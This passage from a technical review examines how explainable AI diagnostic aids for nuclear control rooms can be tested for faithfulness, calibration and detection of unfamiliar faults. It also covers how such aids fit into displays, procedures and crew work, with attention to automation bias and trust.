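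Other versions are designed to avoid this. Grad-CAM uses the later layers of an image-recognition network to score whole regions of the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the network's units, working backwards layer by layer, according to how much each unit contributed.

*Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic assistant built around LRP at the Korean university UNIST. The researchers arranged 391 readings from a simulated pressurised water reactor in a grid of 38 by 50 cells, with the readings from each system side by side. Each cell held the current value and its change over five seconds. They trained a neural network to recognise normal operation and 15 abnormal events, including a steam generator tube leak.

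The network was 99.98% accurate on 315 new simulator runs. That figure must count separate moments within each run, because one wrong answer in 315 would reduce accuracy to 99.7%. Moments from the same run are very similar, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of moments. Even if every run had ended with the right diagnosis, the true error rate per run could still be about 1%. The runs also covered only events the network had learned, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to a new kind of fault.

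The operator sees the name of the event and a plant map with red markers, which are larger for more relevant systems. She can select a system to see its trends. Before drawing the map, the software compares the LRP scores with a model of how water and energy flow through the plant. It finds the paths along which the diagnosed event could spread and keeps only the path with the highest total score.

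In the tube leak case, the three systems with the most relevant readings were the essential service water system, the steam generator and a low-pressure feedwater heater. The filter removed the service water system, and the map showed the steam generator, the heater and the pressuriser. Shin and colleagues count this as a success because the service water system would have confused operators.

The filtered map is easier to read, but it no longer represents the network faithfully. If the network associates tube leaks with the service water system, it may have learned a quirk of the simulator, and an engineer needs to know that. A more serious problem is that the filter starts from the diagnosed event, so if the network wrongly diagnoses a tube leak, the map will still highlight systems that fit one. The aid should at least record the unfiltered scores and warn the operator when the filter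 has removed a highly ranked system.

### Similar past cases and counterfactuals

An aid can also explain a diagnosis by retrieving the most similar cases from its records. In a tube rupture, the operator might see the current water levels plotted over those from two earlier tube ruptures and one failed level instrument. This suits the way experienced people reason, and the operator can see at once if even the closest case is a poor match. VIPER similarly plots the current reading among historical readings from healthy, fouled and damaged pumps. The plot showed that the bearing temperature was in a range typical of the diffuser fault, which the LIME score alone did not show.

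The weak point of explaining a result with similar cases is the measure of similarity. Two cases may match closely on hundreds of readings because the plant was at the same power, yet differ in the one radiation reading that matters. Similar cases are a faithful explanation only if the model decides by comparing cases, or if the software measures similarity using the model's internal representations. Otherwise they are independent evidence, which may be useful but should be labeled differently. The display should also show which cases come from a simulator.

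A counterfactual is the smallest change to the readings that would have changed the diagnosis. Suppose that in the SHAP example, the software makes a reading "not available" by resetting it to its normal value, and that the aid announces a rupture at any output above 0.50. Resetting radiation lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.25, which cancels the diagnosis. Resetting pressuriser level lowers it only to 0.60, so the diagnosis stands. The operator would read, "With normal radiation, this would not be diagnosed as a tube rupture," and would know to check the radiation monitor first.

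Counterfactuals fail when the smallest change describes an impossible plant state, or when several equally small changes exist and the software shows only one. They also need careful wording, because an operator could mistake a statement about the aid's diagnosis for one about the plant, where a normal reading might only mean that the monitor has failed.

### Rules and physics

The explanation from a rule-based model is the rule that applied. *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (2024) compared rules with Shapley diagrams for three failures of an industrial air compressor. For an air leak, a single condition on one valve triggered the rule, which located the fault, while the Shapley diagram showed contributions from many readings. The rules correctly identified the cause of all three failures. Rules fail when nobody foresaw the situation, or when there are too many for anyone to follow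 how they interact.

Physics-based diagnosis checks the readings against equations that hold in a healthy plant. The difference between the two sides of an equation is its residual. For example, the mass of water in a steam generator should change only by the feedwater that enters minus the steam that leaves. If a tube ruptures in steam generator B and the mass rises by 20 kilograms a second with the feedwater shut off and no steam leaving, the residual is 20 kilograms a second. A second equation tracks the mass of the reactor's cooling water in the same way. The pattern of residuals narrows down the cause.

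| Steam generator B's balance | Reactor coolant balance | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | Violated by a similar amount | Tube leak in B |
| Violated | Satisfied | Faulty level or flow instrument on B |
| Satisfied | Violated | Leak elsewhere, or a faulty instrument on the reactor side |

Argonne's PRO-AID works in this way. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a test of it on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. Staff added a false 10 °C to the reading of one temperature sensor on a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero, a combination that matched only a failure of that sensor. The delay comes from a statistical test that stops random noise from triggering a diagnosis.

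An operator can check such a diagnosis by following the same logic, and the software doesn't need past examples of the fault. But a minute is a long time if the crew has ten minutes to identify the broken steam generator. Two faults at once could also produce a pattern that matches neither. Where instruments are missing, PRO-AID calculates "virtual" readings from other sensors, and these are wrong if one of those sensors has failed.

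The published evidence is still limited for such an ambitious system. The sodium test involved one artificial fault. Argonne National Laboratory says that PRO-AID has since diagnosed anomalies in data from two US nuclear utilities and been used in studies with plant operators on a full-scope simulator. The software now ranks possible faults by probability and accounts for uncertainty in both the model and the measurements. Argonne calls the software's precision unprecedented but gives no accuracy figures.

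### Text from a language model

A language model can turn a list of residuals into sentences and answer follow-up questions. In the sodium experiment, the diagnosis came from physics and GPT-4 only described it. A separate program chose what information GPT-4 received, including the sensors, the possible faults and the residuals that each fault would trigger. The input was restricted partly to limit invented facts and partly because the model could take in only about 12 pages of text. Newer models can take in far more.

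The answers were readable, and the main ones were correct. GPT-4 named the right sensor and explained that the other faults would have triggered different residuals, though it didn't say which residual ruled out which fault. Its answer about a healthy sensor was worse. It correctly concluded that the sensor was working normally, but the reasons it gave, that the readings were rising and becoming less consistent, didn't support that conclusion. An operator who reads only the conclusion wouldn't notice the mismatch, and the next answer might give equally fluent reasons for a wrong conclusion.

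Other researchers let the language model make the diagnosis. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, a Hitachi study outside nuclear power, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) found that language models did best when given statistical summaries of sensor data. The models could write detailed justifications but often had difficulty adjusting their predictions when faults recurred, so a well-written justification did not show that the prediction was sound.

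A stricter format may help. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for chemical plants, a language model ranks faults from a fixed catalogue and must list the evidence for and against each one, along with checks an operator could make to tell the faults apart. This is close to what a nuclear crew needs, because every item refers to something on the panel. The developers still treat the result as an inference that may be wrong. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) links a language model to a map of how a nuclear system's components depend on one another. It reports strong results on 60 questions, though even a perfect score on that many would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%.

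Idaho has added a chatbot to VIPER. It retrieves passages from technical documents before answering, and coloured shading shows the confidence score that an automatic fact-check gives each part of the answer. Walker and colleagues also compared its answers with the correct background text, the wrong text and no text, which is a sensible test for any such assistant. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) lists in its references a further Idaho report, published in 2025, on accurate technical text for circulating water systems.

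### Removing the evidence and running the model again

The basic test of faithfulness is to take away the reading that the explanation cites and see whether the diagnosis changes.

1. Save the model's output and its explanation for one case.
2. Replace the highest-scoring reading with a plausible normal value and run the model again.
3. Do the same for the next readings on the list, keeping the earlier replacements.
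4. Repeat the test with readings chosen at random. If the output falls just as quickly, the explanation has not identified the important ones.

In the two-input example, removing radiation lowers the output by 0.70 and removing pressuriser level lowers it by 0.35, so SHAP ranked them correctly. Correlated sensors can make this test misleading too. If two radiation monitors are identical, removing one changes nothing, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that radiation was irrelevant. The test has to remove both at once.

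The replacement value also matters, because setting a temperature to zero would disrupt almost any model's output, whichever readings the explanation cited. Shin and colleagues used the value from the same moment in a normal run. They replaced up to ten readings this way and measured the area under the curve of the network's remaining performance, where a smaller area means a more faithful explanation. LRP scored 9.38, Grad-CAM 9.60 and the basic saliency map 9.96.

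LRP was the best of the three, but removing the readings it ranked highest lowered the network's performance by only about 6% on average, if a score of 10 means that the removals had no effect. This is probably because many of the other 381 readings carry the same information. The red markers on the operator's map may therefore show real evidence, but only a small part of it. Shin and colleagues used the same test to argue that grouping the readings by system made the explanations more faithful than a random order did (9.38 against 9.69). That comparison is weaker because one network may simply be more sensitive to altered readings than the other.

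*Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (2022) checked SHAP scores for reactor faults by removing the inputs they identified as important. Agreement between two explanation methods is a weaker check because both can have the same flaw. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) found that SHAP gave similar results to a tree-based model's importance scores on a simulated dataset. Engineers can test a heat map by scrambling the network's learned weights and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it did not depend on what the network had learned.

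Written explanations need separate tests. The team can change one reading and check that the text changes to match. It should also deliberately give the language model a wrong diagnosis. If the model argues convincingly for steam generator B when the data point to A, its text can't help the crew catch a mistake.

### Showing how sure the aid is

A classifier's output often looks like a probability but isn't one. To check whether an output of 0.90 means a 90% chance of being right, the team collects all the test cases in which the classifier gave about 0.90 and counts how many it got right. If it was right in only 70% of them, the team has to correct the scale before displaying the scores. The test cases have to include difficult ones, such as small leaks and failed monitors, or the corrected scale will be valid only for easy diagnoses.

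Another way to measure uncertainty is to compare several models, as VIPER does. Disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is weaker evidence if all the models learned from the same data. A Bayesian neural network gives a range of predictions instead of a single one, and *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) describes a case where this also improved accuracy. Shin and colleagues mention earlier work that applied SHAP to the uncertainty itself, so an engineer could see which sensor caused the uncertainty.

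The UNIST display leaves out the network's output values to keep it simple, so an operator can't tell a narrow decision from a clear one. In a later UNIST project that partly addresses this, Shin, Bae and Lee (2025), in *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI*, trained a second model on the usual pattern of LRP scores for each event. The second model marks a diagnosis as untrustworthy if its scores don't fit the usual pattern for that event. It caught about 80% of wrong diagnoses in simulator data.

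This use of explanations is clever because the software does the checking that a busy operator can't. It still misses one wrong diagnosis in five, and passing the check may make those diagnoses seem more credible. The rate of false warnings matters just as much. If the network is right in 990 of 1,000 cases and the check wrongly rejects 5% of those, the check would give about 50 false warnings and 8 correct ones, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

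### Recognising an event the aid has never seen

A classifier trained on 15 faults will normally output one of the 15, or "normal", even when the plant has a different fault. Language models can have the same limitation. In one test in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), the instructions for a simulated chemical plant listed five faults and normal operation as the possible answers, so the model would have no correct answer for a sixth fault.

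Engineers can detect unfamiliar events in several ways. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) measures how far a new case is from the nearest training case, using the largest difference on any one reading. Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs data unlike its training data badly, so a large reconstruction error is a warning. Open-set recognition lets a classifier label an event "unknown". *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models* (Kim, Chae and Koo, 2024) applies it to nuclear diagnosis.

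Researchers at Chosun University in Korea put this check first. *Abnormal Diagnosis using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Power Plants* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that checks whether the plant is in a condition it has learned, and only later checks the symptoms against if-then rules and calculates SHAP scores. *A reliable intelligent diagnostic assistant for nuclear power plants* (Park, Jo and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea with an autoencoder and a fast tree-based classifier. The check should come first because a SHAP score for an event outside the training data only explains a guess.

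Idaho's experience shows that the check is hard to do on real plant data. The team trained VIPER's autoencoder only on data from healthy pumps and set its alarm threshold at the largest error in those data. The autoencoder detected fouling with moderate success but missed every diffuser fault. A separate outlier check marked all four test cases as unfamiliar, including the healthy pump. Walker and colleagues suspect that this check had fitted the training data too closely, because those data contained very few diffuser faults.

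The detector therefore needs its own test. The team can leave one fault type out of the training data, then show it to the finished aid and record whether the aid reports something unfamiliar. It should do this for each fault in turn, then for combinations such as a tube rupture with a stuck valve, and for known faults during start-up. The test must also include ordinary operation, to count false alarms. Physics-based residuals are a useful second check. A violated water balance shows that something is wrong even if no one has recorded the fault that caused it.

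### An interpretable model or an explained black box?

Designers could avoid many of these tests by using a model that people can read directly. The rule or equation that produces the diagnosis is also its explanation, so nobody has to check whether a heat map or bar chart is faithful to the model. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* argues that engineers should take this approach and design explainability in from the start instead of adding it later. In its example, a robot that inspects a nuclear waste store uses machine learning only for narrow jobs such as recognising objects in images, and makes its main decisions with explicit logic. If an inspector asks why the robot won't go to a certain place, the software tests the instruction internally and reports the rule that blocked it. The architecture is so far only a proposal.

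The usual argument for black boxes is that they are more accurate. Walker and colleagues' 2023 report describes an inherent trade-off in which the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are the least explainable, while decision trees are the most explainable and least accurate. VIPER's results fit that view, since only the neural network got all four test cases right. A learned model may also pick up a faint pattern across hundreds of sensors that nobody has written an equation for. Supporters can also cite a survey at a 2023 nuclear conference, in which Walker and colleagues found that people would probably be comfortable acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm if the software gave them enough information.

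Neither argument settles the matter for a control room. Four cases prove very little about accuracy, and people can be comfortable with a recommendation without being able to tell when it is wrong. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability isn't inevitable either. When Shin and colleagues rearranged their network's inputs to get clearer explanations, accuracy was 99.98% instead of 99.99%, although the rearranged network was still a black box. Models labeled "interpretable" can also be hard to understand or inaccurate. Nobody can follow a decision tree with thousands of branches during an accident, and a physics-based model is limited by the quality of its equations and sensors.

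The case for the interpretable, physics-based model is stronger when choosing which steam generator to close off, because the physics is well understood, the instruments exist, and a mistake is serious. A black box should replace it only if the black box does clearly better on the same unseen cases, including failed sensors and unfamiliar faults. A black box is better suited to detecting small leaks early, where the crew only has to check the radiation monitors after a false alarm. A plant could run both and use the interpretable model to check the black box. When they disagree, the crew should see both answers and the readings that help distinguish between them.

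## Fitting the advice into displays, procedures and crew work

During an accident, a crew that receives two possible diagnoses, with the readings that distinguish between them, has to find time to look at them while handling alarms and working through a procedure. The design team therefore has to decide when and where the advice appears, how much of it to show, and who sees it. Even a correct diagnosis can distract an operator who is checking that the reactor has tripped, or go unnoticed on a screen that nobody has open.

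### A display for abnormal events

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display designed around the thinking that operators do before they choose a procedure. Cho and Lee, of UNIST, presented it at the PSAM 18 conference in July. They based the design on the decision ladder, Jens Rasmussen's model of how people get from an alert to an action. An operator notices the alert, looks at the readings, identifies the state of the plant, considers alternatives and predicts the consequences of each. Most diagnostic aids deliver only a result, but Cho and Lee want theirs to help with the intermediate steps.

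| Part of the display | What the operator sees at once | What she gets by selecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The number of an abnormal procedure and the name of the fault, in yellow | Other possible faults, with confidence levels |
| Urgency | The time left before the reactor trips, colour-coded | The readings that could cause the trip, with their margins |
| Cause | A plant diagram with the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis in red, orange and yellow | Live readings from that system |
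| Checks | A table showing which of the procedure's entry conditions are true, plus any instrument faults | Current values, setpoints and trends |

A button on the control system's menu bar lights up when the software detects something abnormal, and the operator presses it to open the display. Everything is on one screen, and details of whatever she selects appear in a shared area, so she can look up a trend while still seeing the diagnosis. In a small tube leak, she might see the leak procedure named in yellow and the steam generators marked in red. If the table of entry conditions showed the radiation condition as false, she would have a reason to doubt the diagnosis before opening the procedure.

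That table is the most useful part of the design, because the operator can check it against the written procedure. For a tube rupture, the display would need to show instrument faults more noticeably than in grey, because a fault could invalidate the diagnosis. Once the reactor has tripped, it would also need to replace the countdown to the trip with the time left until the broken steam generator fills. Cho and Lee expect their design to reduce mental load and speed up judgement, but they have not yet tested it with operators.

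### Trials with and without AI recommendations

Researchers at Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations have watched people use AI advice alongside alarms and procedures, though in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 volunteers into four groups and gave each group more support than the one before.

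| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All look alike | On paper | No |
| 2 | Colour-coded by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Colour-coded by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Colour-coded by priority | On screen | Yes |

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral candidates, professors and others. The researchers acknowledge the lack of real control room operators as a limitation. Each participant worked alone at three screens and dealt with three faults:

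1. The automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, so the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump power in the meantime to hold the pressure.
3. A temperature controller failed and manual control didn't work either. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms.

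The AI aid combined a probabilistic model, built from the plant's physical equations, with reinforcement learning. It named the likely fault, sometimes before an alarm sounded, and displayed a shortened procedure with an exact setting for the valve or other control.

Prioritising the alarms made the clearest difference to participants' ratings. In the first scenario, they rated how well they were helped to tell urgent alarms from minor ones at 2.81 without colour-coding and between 4.27 and 4.43 with it. The paper describes the scale as five points in one place and seven in another. Adding the AI aid did not significantly change participants' ratings of how well the procedures supported them.

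Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared people who had only on-screen procedures with people who also had the aid. They list groups of 23 and 25 participants but give the total as 47. On average, participants with the aid reacted and recovered faster, chose settings closer to the prescribed ones, and opened fewer plant screens. But the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The difference in reaction time was statistically significant in the first two scenarios but not in the third, which was the hardest. Of the six parts of the workload questionnaire, only frustration was significantly lower with the aid.

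Participants with the aid also seemed to understand the situation less well when researchers questioned them during the scenario, though a questionnaire afterwards showed no significant difference. Live questions are usually the better measure, but here the groups were not questioned in the same way. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group with the aid got its first question as early as the second minute, while many other participants got theirs around the sixth. Some of the questions put to the group with the aid also concerned the aid's suggestion. A loss of situation awareness is plausible, since eye-tracking showed these participants looking more at the suggestions than at the procedures, but its size is uncertain.

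The trials have two more limits for a nuclear design team. All participants worked through the scenarios in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results for the third scenario. Abbas and colleagues treated the aid's suggested setting as the best available action, so they did not test what happens when the advice is wrong.

### Advice unasked or on request

Unrequested advice can alert the crew to a problem it hasn't noticed, which is most valuable for a small tube leak on a quiet night. Advice given only on request doesn't interrupt anyone, and the crew keeps practising its own diagnosis.

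Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding suggestions at first, so that operators rely on their own judgement and open the advice only if they feel unable to resolve the situation. This fits their observation that many participants preferred the familiar procedures, and that some turned to the aid only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure in full. But the trial didn't compare advice given on request with advice given unasked, so the recommendation is an inference from watching people who got it unasked.

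Several participants also missed a suggestion at first when advice appeared unasked, even though the team had made the acknowledgement box blink whenever the advice changed.

If advice appears only on request, an operator who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask for it. A lit button, as in Cho and Lee's design, is a good compromise because it shows the crew that the aid has detected something without immediately naming a fault. The crew can open the advice at a natural pause, for instance after the first checks that follow a reactor trip. If the crew is about to run out of time to identify the broken steam generator, the advice should appear without a request.

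Once the advice is open, it should change only when the evidence changes enough to matter. A diagnosis that switched every few seconds between a tube rupture and a steam leak would take up more attention than it saved.

### One diagnosis or several

A single diagnosis is quick to read and easy to repeat aloud. Ranked diagnoses help when two faults look alike, and they show the crew that the top one may be wrong. A long list doesn't help, because the crew has to read it and still do the whole diagnosis itself.

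Cho and Lee wanted to offer several candidates instead of one confirmed diagnosis, but their screen shows only the leading candidate until the operator selects it. The busiest operators are the least likely to select it, but they most need to know when the decision was close. The aid could display the second candidate automatically whenever the gap between the top two probabilities is small. If it gave a tube rupture 55% and a steam leak 40%, both would appear, but a candidate at 1% could stay hidden. The team would have to set the threshold by using test cases to find how large the gap must be before the leading diagnosis is reliably right.

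When the operator selects another candidate diagnosis, Cho and Lee's display updates to match it. She could then check whether the entry conditions for a steam leak fit the plant better. The original diagnosis should stay visible meanwhile, or a colleague who glances at the screen could mistake the alternative for the aid's diagnosis.

### Committing to a view first

The design team could also require the operator to state her own diagnosis before she sees the aid's. The crew could then compare two separate judgements and would know to check further if the two differed. This requirement would also protect against automation bias and keep the crew in practice at diagnosis.

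Under the advice of Amazu and colleagues, by contrast, an operator who feels sure of her answer need never look at the suggestion. If she always commits to an answer and then looks at the suggestion, the aid can also catch mistakes she is confident about.

The main drawbacks are time and stubbornness. An operator who has just announced that the leak is in steam generator A may defend that answer against good evidence for B. A written form would be impractical three minutes after a trip, but crews already call out what they see, so a spoken commitment could take only a few seconds: "Tube leak in B, on level and steam line radiation." Naming the evidence makes it easier for the operator to change their mind, because the crew can discuss a reading instead of the operator's competence.

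A small leak leaves enough time to meet this requirement. For a full rupture, the team should test whether it delays isolation, and drop it if the delay outweighs the mistakes the requirement prevents.

### Beside the alarms and the procedure

The Torino team put the alarm list, trends, procedures and AI suggestions on one support screen. Participants did not have to search for the advice, but they saw two sets of instructions side by side: the full procedure and the aid's shortened one, which repeated much of it. Some participants tried to follow both, became confused and thought the two conflicted. Amazu and colleagues report that these participants then performed worse, trusted the aid less and stopped using it.

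An AI aid should not have its own version of a procedure. It can point to the approved procedure, show which entry conditions are met, and mark the step its advice relates to. Cho and Lee put a button beside the diagnosis to open the matching procedure. This saves operators from searching for the procedure but also makes it easy to open the wrong one, so the entry conditions should be visible beside the button.

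Amazu and colleagues advise using the same names and the same number of decimal places on displays and in procedures. If the procedure uses "SG B" and the aid uses "loop 2", an operator has to translate between them under pressure. They also recommend giving exact times instead of instructions to monitor something for a while, because participants who didn't know how long to wait were tempted to act at once.

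Buttons for the advice should look different from buttons that affect the plant. One participant who wanted to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown instead, because both buttons were blue. In a nuclear control room, an operator shouldn't be able to confuse dismissing the aid's advice with dismissing an alarm or confirming a valve movement.

### Who in the crew sees it first

The reactor operator at the panel is best placed to check a diagnosis because the instruments are in front of her. But if she reads the AI's diagnosis that the leak is in B and then announces "B", her colleagues may think she worked it out herself. When the supervisor sees the same answer on his own screen, he may mistake the AI's one diagnosis for two independent ones.

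It makes sense to give the advice to the supervisor first, since the supervisor decides when the crew changes procedures. But supervisors are busy, and operators may hesitate to contradict a diagnosis that comes from their supervisor. The shift technical advisor, where a plant has one, has the most time to compare the aid's answer with other evidence, but may not be in the room during the first minutes of an event.

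A large shared screen shows everyone the same information at the same moment, so a mistake in it can reach the whole crew before anyone has formed an independent view.

For a tube rupture, it would be reasonable to test having the panel operators report the levels and radiation readings before the supervisor or technical advisor opens the advice. Whoever reads the advice aloud should name the source, as in "The aid gives B, with A second." The others can then say which readings agree with it and which don't, before it goes on the shared screen.

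The Torino trials can't settle this question because participants worked alone. Only the third scenario tested communication, and some participants failed to call the supervisor. Those who called were told to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively because so many other alarms were active. In a real crew, a supervisor can repeat an instruction and see whether anyone follows it, but an aid that adds more messages would make the supervisor's job harder.

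### Refusing the advice and recording what happened

The AI group in the trials had an acknowledgement button that was purple while a suggestion was active. Participants pressed the button to accept the suggestion, and it then turned white. They often forgot to press it, so the number of presses is a poor measure of how many suggestions they followed.

A control-room aid needs to distinguish between "seen", "accepted" and "refused", because an operator may see a diagnosis, want to check a monitor, and decide two minutes later. Refusing should take one action and no explanation, since an operator who has to type a reason during an accident may find it easier to agree. She can explain her refusal in the review afterwards.

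After the crew rejects its advice, the aid should alert them again only if important new evidence appears. For example, if the crew rejected B because only one radiation monitor read high, a high reading on a second monitor would justify another alert.

The log should record, with times, the aid's output, the crew's actions, which lower-ranked diagnoses were visible, which procedure was in use, who opened the advice and whether they had already stated a view. Without the order of events, an investigator can't tell whether the operator agreed with the aid or copied it.

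Such records could also be used to monitor operators, who may not welcome it. Abbas and colleagues used logs of the plant and of participants' actions to predict whether a participant would fail, and report 95.8% accuracy. They tested only a few dozen students in one simulated plant, so a plant would need much better evidence before monitoring its crews this way. Operators may also stop refusing advice if they know that every refusal counts against them.

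### Procedure assistants built on graphs and language models

An assistant can also help the crew find the right screen or carry out a procedure step. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Tsinghua University in China that turns written steps into mouse clicks.

1. A tracking program records where people click in the simulator, when they do so, and what the screen looks like there.
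2. The researchers use these records to build a knowledge graph of the control screens by hand. Each button or reading is a point in the graph with a name and a position, and links show which screen leads to it.
3. The software matches a written step to a point in the graph and finds the path to it. To check one steam pressure, for example, the path runs from the start screen through a flowchart menu and a system menu to the right diagram, and then to the reading.
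4. The software performs the clicks itself.

AutoGraph also flags every step that takes several clicks as a possible source of error. Xiao and colleagues report 100% accuracy for this, but the definition almost guarantees that result, since the software only has to count the points on the path.

Six graduate students carried out 29 checks in five scenarios on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM, a gas-cooled reactor. Each check consisted of finding a reading and comparing it with a given value. The AutoGraph software was significantly faster than the students (p < 0.001). This doesn't show whether people work better with the software, and no licensed operators took part.

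Finding a reading is a sensible first use because a mistake is fairly harmless. Clicking on a valve control is riskier, particularly if someone has moved or redesigned a screen since the researchers built the graph. The software would at least have to confirm a control's name before using it. A computerised procedure that displays the live reading beside the step would avoid the clicks needed to find it. Xiao and colleagues argue that visible clicks help operators follow what the software is doing and trust it, but they didn't test this.

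Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, build AutoGraph into a more ambitious assistant.

1. A neural network reads 33 plant measurements and identifies the event.
2. AutoGraph converts the corresponding procedure into paths through the screens.
3. A simulated operator, based on a general model of human perception, memory and movement, estimates how long the steps will take. A language model writes the code for this simulation.
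4. Another program, also using a language model, estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake under current conditions.
5. A "safety gate" combines the two estimates. If the risk is low, the assistant may help with minor navigation. If it is high, the assistant can only make a suggestion, with an explanation of the risk, and a person has to approve any action.

The gate keeps the final decision with the operator, which is a strength. But it estimates the risk of operator error and doesn't check whether the diagnosis is right. If the neural network confuses a tube rupture with a steam leak while the crew is calm, the estimated risk could be low. The gate also gives the operator the most work when she is most overloaded, because that is when it requires her to check and approve. The risk estimate can take up to 150 seconds, a quarter of the time available if the crew has ten minutes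 to identify the broken steam generator.

The test of NuHF-Claw used reactor shutdown procedures and three graduate students, although the paper later refers to six participants. No licensed operators took part. The simulated operator's timings closely matched the students', but the test did not compare people's performance with and without the assistant.

The simulation estimated the workload of three operators during the shutdown at 56, 33 and 37. If tests with real crews confirmed such estimates, a design team could use them to decide which operator has time to read the advice.

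### Signs of poor integration

Duplicated alarms are the easiest sign to find, because the team can count the messages the crew gets about each event. Suppose the aid warns of a leak in B, and the radiation alarm for B sounds a minute later. An operator may treat them as two problems, or as independent confirmations of one. When the alarm sounds, the aid should attach its earlier warning to the alarm instead of announcing the leak again.

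Conflicts with the procedure are harder to spot, since advice can be right and still come at the wrong time. After a rupture, the aid may recommend isolating B while the crew is still working through the general procedure for a reactor trip. If the display doesn't show that isolation belongs to a later procedure, one operator may want to jump ahead while another carries on. In a trial, observers should look for people who keep switching between the advice and the procedure, or who suddenly stop using the aid, as some did in Torino. The approved procedure has to take priority, and the aid should mark any advice that belongs to a later procedure as applying later.

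Crew members may also have different understandings of the situation without realising it. The supervisor might be viewing a steam leak, which he selected as an alternative diagnosis, while the reactor operator sees the original diagnosis of a tube rupture. The team can test for this by pausing the simulator and asking each person separately which steam generator has failed, which procedure is in force and how much time is left. Different answers point to a problem even if the crew has not yet made a mistake.

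The click records show time lost to navigation. One sequence in the NuHF-Claw test took 11 consecutive interactions. In the AutoGraph study, a simulated operator needed about 37 seconds to find and check one reading, so ten checks would use up more than six of the crew's ten minutes. Overlapping screens are worse. Amazu and colleagues cite the accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England, where overlapping displays made some critical alarms hard to identify. A team can time how long operators take to get from the aid's diagnosis to the readings that would disprove it. If this takes more than a few seconds, the team should put those readings on the same screen as the diagnosis.

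## Estimating how the aid changes human error

An operator who runs out of time to check the aid's diagnosis has to act on it or ignore it. She may accept wrong advice and close off steam generator A when the leak is in B, or reject correct advice and keep searching for a leak the aid has already found. Reducing one of these errors can increase the other, since a more prominent display may lead operators to follow good and bad advice alike. The design team has to estimate both errors to find out whether an aid reduces error overall.

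### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the independent check that would have shown it to be wrong. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the automation gave no warning. During a small tube leak, for instance, an operator might dismiss a rising radiation reading because the aid shows no fault. Omissions are probably harder for colleagues to catch, because the display shows no claim to question.

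Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, writes about regulators who use AI to review safety documents. His evidence comes mainly from medicine and aviation. In one randomised study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice still left accuracy 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In another study, trainee doctors interpreted 57% of heart traces correctly without software and 48% with software that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate.

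Pilots have made similar mistakes in flight simulators. Some shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they wouldn't. A design team therefore can't rely on operators' predictions of how they would respond to wrong advice.

Experts are generally less prone to automation bias than novices, but they still make both kinds of error. Stein also cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had missed. This is worrying for nuclear crews, who depend on checking one another, although a crew with assigned roles and separate instruments may do better than those teams. Practice with deliberate automation failures reduces the bias more than a warning that failures are possible. Reliable automation can increase the bias, because people gradually stop looking for mistakes when they almost never find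 any.

### What makes operators trust an aid

How often operators accept advice depends partly on how much they trust its source. In a 2004 paper, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in automation as the attitude that it will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They gave three bases for trust. An operator may trust a diagnostic aid because it has been right before (performance), because she understands how it works (process), or because she knows what its developers built it to do (purpose).

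Understanding how the aid works gives an operator reason to be extra cautious in unfamiliar conditions, such as start-up, while trust based only on the aid's past performance does not.

*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 human factors papers to find what might affect trust in language models at nuclear plants. It sorted the papers into four groups: the model's trustworthiness (21 papers), its performance (nine), the operator's skill (five) and perceived risk (six). These counts don't show which factor has the largest effect, and the review did not include a trial with operators.

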